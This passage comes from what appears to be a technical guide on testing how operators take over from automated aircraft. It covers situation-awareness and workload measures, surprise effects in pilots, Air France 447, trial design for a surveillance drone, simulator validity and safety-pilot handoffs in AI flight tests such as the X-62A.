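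Confidence is still worth recording with each answer, because operators who are wrong may look for more information if they are unsure but have no reason to if they are sure. In this example, the first group's confidence was 10 points below its accuracy, and the second group's was 70 points above.

### What eyes and actions reveal

Eye tracking records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order. For the surveillance aircraft, the useful measures would be the time from the alert to the first look at the camera view, and whether that look came before the turn. Eye tracking can work in a live trial because it records continuously and the operator doesn't have to do anything. However, changing light makes it less reliable, glasses can make it uncomfortable, and the equipment needs adjusting for each person.

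Eye tracking reveals little about comprehension or projection, because an operator can stare at the camera view without noticing that the river is on the wrong side. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared eye tracking with more direct measures. Ten of these studies used SAGAT or a variant, and four of the ten found a significant correlation between its scores and at least one eye measure. Workload and emotion also affect eye measures.

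Brain recordings might eventually reveal more. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested electrical recordings and recordings based on blood oxygen, each with fewer than 30 participants. For now, these recordings are better suited to research than to judging whether an operator understood a handoff.

An operator's actions can be more informative if testers design the scenario so that different beliefs lead to different choices. For example, the false map might show the boundary on the left while the camera and compass show it on the right. An operator who believes the map will turn right, into the forbidden airspace, while one who has noticed the error will turn left. The log records the choice without interrupting the operator, and the method works in live trials where the boundary is imaginary.

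Some operators will turn the correct way by chance. If 16 of 20 correctly turn left, and those who did not know which way to turn guessed with even odds, the best estimate is that 12 knew and 4 of the other 8 guessed correctly. Repeating the scenario with the boundary on the other side would help to distinguish knowledge from luck, but operators may distrust the map after the first run.

### Fitting the questions into an operational test

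| Method | What it measures | Disturbance | Use in a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Knowledge at the freeze | Stops the mission | No, except during planned pauses |
| SPAM | Speed of finding correct answers | Competes with the task | Only where a distraction is safe |
| SART | The operator's own impression | None during the mission | Yes |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looks | Little, once fitted | Yes, with calibration |
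| Actions | Choices that suggest what the operator believed | None | Yes |

The methods that are easiest to fit into a live trial are also the least direct. Green and colleagues found that operational testing measures awareness mostly through surveys. They warn against relying on surveys when awareness is a critical part of the system under test, though a proven survey may be enough when the system only has to avoid making awareness worse.

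They solve this by adding short tests in which questions are acceptable. These could be simulator missions or an "excursion", which is a simplified exercise lasting less than a day. In an excursion, testers know the true situation throughout and can pause to question some of the participants. For the surveillance aircraft, most operators would fly normal missions without interruption to provide realistic takeover times. A few would then face the same faults in a simulator with freezes. If testers found during the freezes that many operators believed the false map, fast turns in the main trial would be less reassuring.

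If a system is meant to improve awareness, its requirements should state which level of awareness it will improve and how, and evaluators should compare it with the equipment it replaces. Green and colleagues also suggest using reports that units already make. Commanders list the facts they most need from the field, so testers could check how many of those facts operators reported, how accurately and how quickly. This would cause no disruption, but nobody has yet validated it as a measure of awareness.

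### Workload

An operator can understand the situation and still have no capacity left for a second problem. The usual measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means a heavier load on every scale. In the full version, operators also go through all 15 pairs of scales and choose which one in each pair mattered more. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it.

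| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Dividing the total of 1,090 by 15 gives a workload score of about 73. A plain average of the six ratings, which many researchers use to save time, gives 55. The test plan should therefore state which version it uses, and nobody should compare scores across the two versions.

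Operators fill in the workload form afterwards, so it doesn't disturb the mission. An operator asked about a whole two-hour flight may average twenty frantic seconds with a long quiet period, so the team should ask about the handoff alone, as soon as the aircraft is safe. If two displays give equal takeover times but workload scores of 73 and 45, the second probably leaves the operator more capacity to handle a simultaneous fault. A trial with two faults could confirm this.

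### Whether reliance follows reliability

Trust is the operator's attitude to the system, and reliance means following its advice. An overloaded operator may rely on a system they distrust, so a trust questionnaire cannot show whether operators would follow a wrong position report. To find out, testers need to vary how often the system is right and record when operators follow it.

Suppose the aircraft recommends 100 headings in each of two sessions, and 90 are right in one session and 60 in the other. Operators can follow each one or reject it after checking the camera view. A decision is correct if the operator follows a right heading or rejects a wrong one. The table compares three invented operators.

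| Operator | Follows advice, 90% reliable | Right decisions | Follows advice, 60% reliable | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| Follows at the system's rate, without checking | 90% | 82% | 60% | 52% |
| Checks, then follows 95% of good and 20% of bad advice | 88% | 94% | 65% | 89% |

The second operator follows the system's advice exactly as often as the system is right, but makes the most mistakes because they reject good and bad advice alike. Testers who compared only the overall rates would mistake this for well-judged trust. They need to report separately how often operators follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

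A trial should also make the system's recommendations less reliable partway through a session, without warning, and count how many errors occur before operators start checking more often. It might then restore the reliability to see whether operators keep rejecting good advice. But people who see an error in every ten recommendations soon learn to check. If the real aircraft's recommendations are wrong once in a thousand times, operators in service will probably check less than those in the trial. Some sessions should therefore contain a single error after a long run of good advice.

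### Does awareness explain anything?

Critics have questioned whether situation awareness explains performance. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that terms such as situation awareness and complacency are folk models, everyday labels that substitute for an explanation. Suppose investigators conclude that an operator flew into forbidden airspace after losing situation awareness. If their only evidence for the loss is that the aircraft crossed the boundary, they have restated what happened without explaining it. No result could prove such an explanation wrong, because every failure would count as a loss of awareness.

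Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that evidence could prove claims about them wrong.

The reply holds when testers measure awareness separately, before they know the outcome. An operator can fail the awareness questions and still save the aircraft, or answer them all correctly and crash. The awareness scores also don't just repeat the performance results, because two measures of the same thing should have a correlation far higher than 0.26. But the weak correlation supports the critics on another point, because it means that awareness leaves most failures unexplained. Bakdash concluded that improving awareness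 may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

A test team can check this for its own aircraft by giving one group of operators a display that marks the satellite position as unreliable, giving another group the old display, and comparing the groups' answers and boundary crossings. If the new display improved the answers but crossings stayed the same, the programme would have no reason to accept better awareness scores as evidence of safety.

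Dekker later objected that investigators and courts use the phrase "loss of situation awareness" to blame individuals. *Broken components versus broken systems* replies that he assumed only one approach to the concept, in which awareness belongs to an individual. It defends another approach, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, so the system loses it. The jammed aircraft fits this approach well, because the receiver, the map and the operator can each work as designed while none of them has the aircraft's true position.

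Testers can avoid the circular explanation without settling the theory by reporting what operators believed and where they looked. Engineers cannot tell what to fix from a report that "operators lost situation awareness." They can change the display and repeat the test if they know, for example, that 13 of 20 operators believed the map position 10 seconds after the alert, and that 11 of those 13 never looked at the camera view.

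## Designing a trial the operator cannot anticipate

Operators who know that a fault is coming watch for it and may decide what to do before it happens. In service, most handoffs will come when the operator does not expect one. In the earlier example, the median takeover time was 8 seconds, and 91 per cent of operators took over within the 18-second budget. Suppose the test team had warned those operators, and that operators without a warning had a median of 11 seconds and the same relative spread. Only about 79 per cent of the unwarned operators would take over in time.

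### What surprise does to trained pilots

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots flew a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the versions they had practised in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms, pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills never make pilots practise recognising an emergency.

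An evaluator who ran only the familiar versions would have reported a perfect score. But the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to recognise, even for a pilot who expected trouble, so the study does not show how much of the drop in performance was due to surprise.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested pilots on the same emergency with and without surprise. They noted that the 2013 study reported no check that its pilots had been surprised, and they included such a check in their own. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. In one run, the researchers told the pilot that the aircraft would stall at a landmark. In the other, the pilot believed that a new part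 of the experiment, on disorientation, had begun, and the stall came about five seconds before the landmark. Half the pilots faced the surprise stall first.

The researchers scored each pilot on four steps of the recovery procedure, such as lowering the nose before doing anything else. No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when warned. Six completed the same number, six completed one fewer, three two fewer and five three fewer, an average loss of 1.35 steps.

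All the pilots still recovered safely. They had practised only briefly, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise better. The researchers also asked them to look away and rate their motion sickness as the surprise stall began, so distraction probably accounts for some of the difference. But pilots reported similar anxiety in both runs, and real danger could make the effect worse.

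The paper defines surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense. A slow drift off course can surprise an operator without startling them, while a siren in a quiet control room can startle someone who knew it would sound. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warns that under either effect people may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. New Zealand CAA's *Startle!* (2017), a regulator's article for pilots, reports that some pilots respond quickly, some respond after a long delay and a few freeze.

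### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigator, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so control passed to the two copilots.

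| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and one copilot says he has the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the flying pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other copilot takes control without announcing it, and the first almost immediately takes it back |
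| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

This crew would have scored very well if evaluators had timed only the first control input. But that input destabilised the aircraft, and BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall or took the actions that could have ended it. The crew therefore never completed the takeover.

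The crew saw the effects of the fault but no clear cause, and BEA found that they did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it. The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered, the aircraft had climbed and lost about 50 knots. Later, the stall alarm misleadingly stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and returned after the pilot did something helpful. The captain had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in a recent training season, but the situation he came back to no longer looked like that exercise.

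A test team could stage a similar handoff with the surveillance aircraft. Interference with the satellite signal would last 30 seconds and then clear, leaving the autopilot off, several alerts on the screen and the aircraft in a turn the operator had not ordered. The team would record whether the operator dealt with the turn or kept troubleshooting the signal after it was working again. In a station with two operators, the team should also log every exchange of control, including unannounced ones.

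### More automation, worse recovery

The Air France crew had an aircraft that normally flew itself, and Bainbridge's argument suggests this would have made the handoff harder. A 2014 meta-analysis tested the general idea by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given job or took over later stages of the work. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship.

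| Result | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Operator's workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

If ties are ignored, a correlation of −0.34 means that the more automated of two systems led to worse recovery about two times in three. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to helping choose the action.

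The recovery result is weaker than the one for routine work. It is based on nine of the 18 experiments, and only five of those nine showed worse recovery with more automation. The researchers also used one-sided statistical tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. On two-sided tests, neither the recovery result nor the awareness result would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

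Kaber, another automation researcher, worried that individual experiments gave inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can predict performance in a reasonably complex system from a scale of automation. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so a pattern found in simple tasks may not carry over to a control room. Wickens (2017), who helped develop the trade-off model, replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simplifying and elaborating the model could answer some of the concerns about its use in design. Johnson (2025) still cites the meta-analysis as showing clear trade-offs.

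The sceptics have the better case on prediction, because a programme cannot predict how its own operators will recover from an average correlation across laboratory tasks. The meta-analysis is still a good reason to score routine work and failures separately. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* describes an experiment closer to military work. It compared full automation with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. According to the paper's 2014 summary, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation.

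A more automated design can be the better choice even if operators recover a smaller share of its failures. Suppose extra automation cuts losses in routine flight from 40 to 10 per 10,000 flights, but operators recover only 75 per cent of automation failures instead of 90 per cent. If the automation fails on 100 of those flights under either design, total losses fall from 50 to 35. If it fails on 300, they rise from 70 to 85. The team therefore needs the failure rate as well as the trial results to decide between the designs.

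### Choosing the operators

The operators in the trial should resemble the people who will use the system, including those who are out of practice. Experts can make a design look better than it is. In an A320 simulator study of 16 pilots, test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react to unreliable airspeed, while airline pilots took 43.

Total experience is a poor guide to recent practice, so the team needs a record of both. The copilot in the left seat of Air France 447 had 4,479 hours on that type of aircraft but only six landings in the previous three months. Regulators face a similar problem when they set minimum experience for pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) notes that a 1971 study offered regulators specific guidance.

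Landman and colleagues excluded simulator instructors, former air force pilots, glider pilots and anyone expecting jet lag, which made the effect of surprise easier to detect. An operational trial has a different purpose, so its sample should include tired operators and former fighter pilots if the unit does.

How operators practise before the trial also affects the result. In another simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a varied order without knowing what was coming, while ten others practised the same kinds of failure in predictable blocks. All 20 then met an unexpected combination of failures. Nine of the ten whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. A test team should give operators the training the unit will actually provide, and should not rehearse the test event during familiarisation.

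No training syllabus covers every failure. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that checklists will eventually prove insufficient because advanced aircraft have too many possible states. They predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more individual as automation improves. The trial should therefore include at least one event that the operator's manual does not cover, chosen from the hazards the team has already identified.

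### Monitoring time and other work

The monitoring period before a fault should be long enough for attention to fade. The pilots in the stall experiment had flown for about three minutes before each test stall, and the drivers studied by Gold and colleagues had travelled for about 14 minutes. Air France 447 had been in the air for 3 hours and 41 minutes when its autopilot disconnected. If surveillance operators work four-hour shifts, their response to a handoff after ten minutes is weak evidence of how they would respond in the third hour.

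The operator should not be able to predict the fault from its timing. Suppose every run contains a fault between one and two hours after the start, with every minute equally likely. An operator who has worked this out has good reason to become more alert as the run goes on. At the one-hour mark, the chance of a fault in the next ten minutes is one in six. If no fault has occurred by 90 minutes, the chance is one in three, and by 110 minutes a fault in the next ten is certain. If half the runs contain no fault, these chances fall to about 8, 11 and 14 per cent.

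During those hours, operators need the work they would have in service, such as a second aircraft to supervise or reports to write. Evaluators should score that work and tell operators so, or operators will sensibly ignore it and watch for the fault. The team should also measure where people look, because automation's effect on attention is hard to predict. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier results on workload as mixed, with some studies finding less than ideal levels and others finding levels similar to those in manual driving.

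### Mixing real handoffs with false alarms

If every alert in a trial is real, operators soon learn to act without checking. In service, they may have dismissed nine false alarms before the real one. As far as time allows, the trial should match both how often alerts come in service and how many are false. If an operator in service receives an alert every two hours and one in ten requires a takeover, a real handoff comes once every 20 hours on average. At that rate, a trial with one handoff for each of 24 operators would take about 480 hours of monitoring in total. Most teams will have to compress this and should report how they did so.

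Evaluators should count needless takeovers as well as missed ones. An operator who takes control at every alert never misses a real handoff, but may repeatedly take over from an aircraft that was flying safely.

Testers should also ask operators what they thought had gone wrong. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that Boeing engineers analysed 69 take-offs that crews had abandoned, and found that the crews had misread the cause in 53.8 per cent. The cases came from a study of runway overruns, so they overrepresent bad outcomes. They still show why trials should sometimes pair a dramatic alert with a harmless cause, or a mild alert with a serious one.

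### Crossing the factors

A factor is a condition the team varies on purpose, such as monitoring time or the wording of the alert. Crossing two factors means testing every combination of their values. If all the long runs used a vague alert and all the short runs used a specific one, the team could not tell which factor had slowed the operators.

Crossing two factors also reveals combinations that are worse than you would expect from either factor alone. The table shows how many operators in each group turned the aircraft in time in an invented trial with four groups of six.

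| | Specific alert | Vague alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes of monitoring | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 90 minutes of monitoring | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

With a vague alert, there is one fewer success after a short wait and three fewer after a long one. If the team had tested the alerts only in short runs, it might have accepted the vague wording. With six people in each group, this pattern could also be due to chance, so the team would need to calculate how many operators to test to be sure of the result.

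The order of runs can mislead in a similar way. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared flying a simulated strike mission without assistance, with an autopilot that the pilot could activate, and with an AI that recommended when to take over. Average performance scores were 64, 81 and 89 per cent. Participants flew the three versions in that order, then repeated the sequence. The paper presents this as a way to manage learning effects, but the AI version still came two sessions after the unassisted one each time. If practice added 3 points per session, it would account for 6 points of the difference between their scores. Starting different participants with different versions would remove most of this bias.

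The mission also stayed the same across all six sessions, apart from details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies. The repetition made performance easier to compare, but by the third session few participants can have been surprised by anything in the mission.

### Surprising each person only once

After the first unexpected fault, an operator knows that the trial includes faults and can anticipate another. Similarly, in driving studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took back control one second faster on average the second time than the first. To preserve the surprise, a team can give each operator only one event, spread several different events among uneventful runs, or use a cover story.

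Testing each operator on only one handoff gives the cleanest evidence, because nobody has practised and the result resembles the first real handoff of an operator's career. But 24 handoffs then require 24 operators, and a small drone unit may not have that many. Each operator also meets only one condition, so differences between operators can be mistaken for differences between conditions. If the vague alert happened to go to slower operators, it would look worse than it is.

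Giving each operator several events produces more data and lets the team compare the same person's responses across events. The events must differ in cause, timing and correct response so that operators can't predict later ones from the first. Uneventful runs in between help restore the expectation that nothing will happen, though probably not completely. Pooling first events with later ones would therefore overstate the number of real surprises.

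A cover story can keep the operator's attention elsewhere. Landman and colleagues told pilots that the second half of the session would test disorientation illusions, and asked about disorientation in the questionnaire beforehand. In the surprise run, no pilot expected the stall at the landmark. Military testers might tell operators that the session is about the quality of their surveillance reports. Such a story soon stops working, because one participant can reveal it to a whole squadron.

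Deception has ethical limits too. The pilots in the stall experiment gave written consent, and an ethics committee approved the work. A cover story can reasonably hide when a fault will occur or what the session measures, but it should not hide a physical risk or anything else that might lead someone to refuse to take part. The team should explain the deception soon afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Military operators may feel unable to refuse a commander, or fear that a poor result will reach their personnel file. Someone outside their chain of command should ask for consent, and the results should stay out of those files. In live flight, the safety operator and airspace controllers must know the whole plan.

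The team can often avoid lying by telling operators that only some runs contain faults, without saying which. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Startle Update*, describes European simulator research that took a similar approach, in which crews met unexpected threats during a scenario they had been briefed on. Operators will be somewhat more alert than in service, but they will trust the next briefing, whereas a unit that has been deceived may not.

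### An illustrative plan for 24 operators

The planned simulator trial of the surveillance aircraft measures how monitoring time, the wording of the alert and recent practice affect the way an operator handles a first unexpected handoff. All numbers in the plan are illustrative.

The team recruits 12 operators who have practised a handoff within the past 30 days and 12 who have not practised one for at least 90 days. It then randomly assigns the operators in each group to one of four conditions. The specific alert reads "Satellite position unreliable", and the vague one reads "Navigation fault".

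| Last practice | 20 minutes, specific alert | 20 minutes, vague alert | 90 minutes, specific alert | 90 minutes, vague alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3 operators | 3 operators | 3 operators | 3 operators |
| At least 90 days ago | 3 operators | 3 operators | 3 operators | 3 operators |

Each comparison of two alerts or two monitoring times has 12 operators in each group. The comparison between operators with and without recent practice is less reliable, because the team did not decide who had practised, and those who had may also be more motivated or have easier schedules. The forbidden airspace lies to the left for half the operators and to the right for the rest, so that the team doesn't mistake a memorised turn for understanding.

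Every operator has a familiarisation session that covers the controls and the aircraft's fallbacks but not satellite interference. The six runs then take place over two days, with breaks between them.

| Run | Day | What happens | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | An hour of routine flight without a real fault | Baseline for attention and other work |
| 2 | 1 | Satellite interference after about 20 or 90 minutes | The main result: a first, unexpected handoff |
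| 3 | 2 | An hour of routine flight without a real fault | Lets expectations settle |
| 4 | 2 | Runtime assurance makes an abrupt turn after about 40 minutes and hands over control | A second unexpected handoff with a different cause |
| 5 | 2 | Half an hour with false alarms only | Needless takeovers |
| 6 | 2 | Interference again, announced five minutes ahead, with the boundary on the other side | Performance with a warning |

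Before the first run, the team truthfully tells operators that any run may contain faults and can last up to two hours. It varies the exact start of the faults in runs 2 and 4 by a few minutes. In run 2, every operator receives two false alarms before the real alert, so that the 90-minute groups don't get more practice at dismissing alarms. The false alarms are closer together in the shorter runs, however. Throughout runs 1 to 5, operators also supervise a second aircraft and report vehicles that its camera detects.

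The log records the times of the fault, its detection, the alert, the operator's first command, the first effective action and the return to a safe course. It also records the closest distance to the boundary, any needless takeover and whether the operator or the system had control at each moment. An eye tracker shows when the operator first looked at the camera view. Evaluators also score the vehicle reports before and after the alert. The National Academies describe a method from Gorman and colleagues that also follows people and machines before, during and after a disturbance.

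The simulation does not freeze during run 2. As soon as the aircraft is safe or has been lost, the operator reports what they thought was wrong, which position source they trusted, how surprised they were on a scale from 0 to 10, and whether anybody had told them what to expect. They then complete the workload questionnaire.

The trial produces 72 handoffs, but only the 24 in run 2 are first surprises. Suppose 18 of 24 operators turn the aircraft in time in run 2, and 23 of 24 do so in run 6, when the fault is announced. A team that tested only the announced fault would report a success rate of 96 per cent, although the rate for unwarned operators was 75 per cent. Part of the gap comes from practice, since the announced run always comes last. Reversing the order for some operators would separate the effect of practice from that of the warning, but those operators would no longer be surprised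 by their first handoff.

With four simulator stations, the trial takes 12 working days. The team should test the operators in three batches of eight, with one person from each of the eight groups in every batch, so that a leak in the second week doesn't favour one condition. It should also ask operators not to discuss the runs until everyone has finished, and compare the first batch with the last. If an operator admits hearing about the interference, the team keeps the result, labels it, and reports the success rate with and without it. That rule has to be in the test plan before the first run, or the team could later drop whichever operators spoiled the result.

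## Moving from the simulator to live trials

In the illustrative simulator trial, 18 of 24 unwarned operators turned the surveillance aircraft in time. A programme that wants to rely on that result has to establish how similar it would be with a real aircraft.

A drone operator can sit at the same console in a simulator and in service, so the main differences are the aircraft, the data link and the consequences. Because no real aircraft is at risk in a simulator, an operator may wait longer before taking over, or try a riskier recovery, than they would in service.

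| Question about the handoff | Where to test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which alert do operators notice sooner? | Simulator | Every operator can face the same fault |
| Do operators know that the map is false? | Simulator | Testers can stop the mission to ask |
| What happens if the operator acts too late? | Simulator | A late turn harms nobody |
| How long do requests and commands take to arrive? | Live | A model may leave out some of the real link's delays and dropouts |
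| Does the aircraft lurch when control changes hands? | Simulator, then live | The answer depends on real controls and real air |
| How long do operators take? | Both | The simulator allows more surprises, and live runs show whether the times are realistic |

### Rankings and seconds

A simulator has relative validity if its results rank conditions in the same order as real-world results, and absolute validity if the numbers also match. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two alerts, but checking an 18-second deadline requires absolute validity.

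In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator, and 12 others in a Tesla on a public motorway, to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers on the road were generally faster, but the times in the two settings were strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that the simulator's relative validity was high. They found no significant difference in workload, although with only 12 people on the road they could easily have missed a moderate one.

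Takeover times in the simulator can correlate strongly with those in flight and still be far off. Suppose three alerts give median takeover times of 8, 10 and 12 seconds in the simulator, and 10, 12.5 and 15 seconds in flight. The ranking is the same and the correlation is perfect. But with the spread assumed earlier, 91 per cent of operators using the first alert would meet the 18-second deadline in the simulator, and only 84 per cent in flight. If operators were faster in live trials than in the simulator, as the drivers were, the simulator would make the design look worse than it is.

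To check whether simulator results match live results, the team can have a group of operators handle the same safe handoff in the simulator and in a live trial, with half starting in each. The test plan should state in advance how large a difference the team will accept. If the difference is larger, the team can still use the simulator to compare designs, but needs live data to judge the deadline for taking control.

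### From software to flight

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of steps between simulation and flight. Engineers start with textbook equations, then move to a detailed simulation checked against spacecraft data. Next they connect the real flight computer to the simulation, followed by real sensors and actuators. Robots can imitate the vehicle's motion before the autonomy flies. The autonomy has to meet set criteria before advancing to each new step.

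At every step, the autonomy's decisions affect what happens next, whereas traditional spacecraft tests often replay recorded data. A recording would be little use for testing a handoff, because the recorded aircraft would keep drifting towards the boundary even after the operator turned it. The framework does not cover human takeovers, so a team testing handoffs would have to add its own criteria. For example, it might require the safety operator to have regained control during each planned manoeuvre in the simulator before anyone attempts that manoeuvre in the air.

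A simulation can also leave out the problem that would cause a handoff. In the AlphaDogfight trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated combat. Browne, Harp and colleagues, in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), point out that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which the pilot lacked. A faulty sensor could not have caused a handoff in those fights. CNAS recommends that the Department of Defense give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each have to build their own.

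### Mixing live and simulated parts

Testers can replace part of a live trial with a simulation. Hobbs and colleagues planned this for Have Leash, their hypothetical formation flight with a neural network flying the wingman. The leader can be live (a real aircraft), virtual (flown by a person in a ground simulator) or constructive (generated by a computer). With a virtual or constructive leader, the wingman receives position signals for an aircraft that isn't there, which saves the cost of a second aircraft and removes the risk of hitting it.

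Replacing a real leader with a virtual one also changes the safety pilot's task. The pilot is supposed to keep the leader in sight and check the instruments against the view outside. Because the pilot can't see a virtual leader or collide with it, the pilot may take over later than with a real one. The team should keep takeover times from the two kinds of run separate until it has compared them.

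The team could fly the real surveillance aircraft over a test range and set an imaginary boundary several kilometres inside the real one. The team could also feed a false position into the navigation software instead of broadcasting an interfering signal. An ordinary operator could then miss the deadline without endangering anyone.

The results are only as good as the match between the simulated parts and reality, so the team needs to make several checks:

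- The false position should drift in the same way as positions recorded under real interference.
- The safety operator's display must keep showing the true position.
- Clocks on the aircraft, at the ground station and in the simulation must agree.
- The simulator should reproduce live flights that the team did not use to tune it.

If a check shows that the real aircraft behaves differently from the simulated one, the operator's deadline to act can change. For example, if the real aircraft takes 2 seconds longer to turn, the operator has 2 seconds less to act.

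### The safety operator's job

The wingman in Have Leash carries two people. A safety pilot flies it to the test range and between test points (single planned manoeuvres), and stays ready to take over during each one. A test pilot or engineer selects each test point, switches the neural network on, and switches it off when the test point ends. The safety pilot then resumes control.

Each completed test point ends with a planned handoff, which the crew can rehearse on the ground. The engineer calls the end of the test point and switches off the network. The pilot takes the controls, checks that the aircraft responds, and says so before anyone starts the next test point. Evaluators should keep the times of these handoffs separate from those of unplanned ones, because the pilot knows when to expect a planned handoff.

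Control can also return to the safety pilot in three unplanned ways. The pilot can press a switch, or a monitor can disconnect the network when the aircraft exceeds a limit on, say, airspeed or roll. Control also goes to the pilot by default if runtime assurance, which checks the network's commands and passes them on, stops sending any. The pilot's switch works through the same monitor that enforces the limits, so one fault could disable both the switch and the limits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to give the pilot control if the monitor fails, and suggest two to four redundant paths for the pilot's commands. A ground test should disable the monitor and each path in turn to confirm that the pilot still gets control.

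The briefing before every test has to cover the limits, because a pilot who doesn't know them may take over while the aircraft is still safe and waste the test point. It also has to cover dangers that the automatic protections don't guard against. In Have Leash one of these is jet wash, the disturbed air behind the leader. The wingman should stay 50 feet from the path the leader has flown in the past minute, but only the pilot enforces this. Crossing the wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it could cause a loss of control, so two competent pilots might reasonably disconnect at different moments.

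The plan also restricts the flights to daylight, clear weather and airspace with no enemy interference. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes control until that aircraft leaves. These rules protect the crew but exclude many of the conditions in which an operational handoff would occur.

### The X-62A dogfights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests AI on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, agents that had learned to dogfight in simulation flew the aircraft with safety pilots on board. The first flights were over several days in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

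The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the aircraft approaching nose to nose. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, and a safety pilot could not have waited to see whether the agent would turn away.

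Published accounts differ on the number of flights. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports 21 in total, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 before the dogfights began. Kohler's total is more likely to be right, because DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Department of Defense's figure of 21 covers the whole period from December 2022 to September 2023.

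Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 5,000 between flights. It sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. The programme therefore tested a changing system, and a problem on one flight may have involved code that the team had replaced by the next.

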